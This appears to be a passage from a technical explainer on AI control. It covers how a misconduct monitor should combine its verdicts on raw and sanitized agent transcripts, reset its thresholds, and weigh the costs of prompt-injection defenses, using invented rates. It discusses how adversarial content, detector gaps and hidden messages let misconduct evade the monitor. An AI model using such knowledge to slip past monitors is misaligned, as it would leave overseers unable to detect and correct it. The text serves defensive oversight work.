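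In the earlier invented example, the monitor caught 90% of plain misconduct on raw text and 80% on cleaned text. For misconduct with adversarial content, the figures were 20% and 70%. Suppose the system now flags a case if either reading does, as with separate monitors for reasoning and actions. Recall is then at least 90% on plain misconduct and 70% on adversarial cases. If the two readings miss cases independently, recall is:

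- Plain misconduct: 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 98%
- Misconduct with adversarial content: 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 76%

If each reading flags 1% of harmless cases, the combined false-positive rate can reach 2%. A fair comparison would therefore also allow a single reading a 2% rate. Alternatively, limiting each reading to 0.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 1%.

Requiring both readings to flag a case would be a poor defense, because an attacker would only have to fool the raw reading. Recall on adversarial cases could therefore not exceed 20%. Averaging the scores has a similar weakness. If the raw text scores 0.05 and the cleaned text scores 0.80, the average is 0.425, which falls below a threshold of 0.5. Taking the higher score would flag the case.

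### Why the errors overlap

Independence is even less likely here than between separate reasoning and action monitors, because the same monitor reads two versions of the same events.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine LLM judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Choosing a different model family reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across model families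 and prompt styles.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of the two readings, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The average correlation between the ten judges' errors was about 0.2. The table uses that value for the invented example, although the errors in two readings by one monitor may well be more strongly correlated.

| Outcome when either reading can flag | Complete overlap | Correlation of 0.2 | Independent errors |
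|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, plain misconduct | 90% | 95.6% | 98% |
| Recall, adversarial content | 70% | 72.3% | 76% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Adding the raw reading to the cleaned one gains only 2.3 points on adversarial cases at a correlation of 0.2. It helps mainly with plain misconduct, where it recovers much of the evidence the transform destroyed.

### What a disagreement can reveal

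Suppose the operator checks 10,000 transcripts, of which 50 contain plain misconduct and 50 contain misconduct with adversarial content. With the same invented rates and independent errors, the verdicts would be:

| Flagged version | Plain misconduct | Adversarial misconduct | Harmless | Share that is misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36 | 7 | 1 | 98% |
| Cleaned only | 4 | 28 | 98 | 25% |
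| Raw only | 9 | 3 | 98 | 11% |
| Neither | 1 | 12 | 9,703 | 0.1% |

Most disagreements between the monitor's verdicts on the raw and cleaned text are false alarms, but the outputs that cause them are still far more likely than the average output to involve misconduct. If only the cleaned version triggers a flag, the transform may have removed text that was misleading the monitor. If only the raw version does, the transform may have removed evidence, such as an admission. A reviewer can check the log to see what the transform changed.

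Disagreements also help test the sanitizer. If the monitor flags many known cases of misconduct only in their raw form, the sanitizer is probably removing too much. Agreement is weaker evidence that the sanitizer works, since the monitor missed 12 of the 50 adversarial cases in the example in both raw and cleaned form.

### Resetting the threshold

To reset the monitor's threshold for cleaned text, the operator runs harmless transcripts through the complete sanitizer, has the monitor score them, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach.

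Setting a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate takes many harmless transcripts. With 1,000 transcripts, the ten highest scores determine the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The transcripts should resemble the monitor's real work, since a transform may affect code and conversation differently.

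For dual-view checking, the operator should set both thresholds on the same transcripts and measure the combined false-alarm rate directly instead of guessing how much the false alarms overlap. The operator should also recalibrate when the sanitizer's model or prompt changes, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

### Cost and delay

Mavali and colleagues list the extra model calls that each defense makes for every tool output. SIC makes two. PromptArmor makes one, plus another if it detects an injection. Task Shield makes one, plus one for each instruction it finds.

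Running time depends on how much text the sanitizer writes as well as on the number of calls, because language models write much more slowly than they read. Geng and colleagues' sanitizer writes a single token per pass and takes about 1.8 seconds on a text of several thousand tokens, whereas a paraphraser has to rewrite the whole text. In dual-view checking of a 100,000-token transcript with a paraphraser, the monitor reads about 200,000 tokens, while the paraphraser reads 100,000 and writes nearly as many.

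Cleaning only suspicious passages takes less compute than cleaning everything. *CausalArmor* (2026) calls its sanitizer only when untrusted text seems to be driving the agent's next action. But text that the detector misses reaches the monitor unchanged, as with hidden messages.

Other ways to save compute or time don't depend on a detector. If normalization doesn't change a text, the monitor needs to read it only once. The monitor can also judge the raw text while the sanitizer runs, so a flag on the raw version can block an action immediately. Approval has to wait until the monitor has read the cleaned version. If that takes too long, the operator could let reversible actions proceed after the raw reading and hold only irreversible ones, such as deleting a backup, until the monitor has read both versions.
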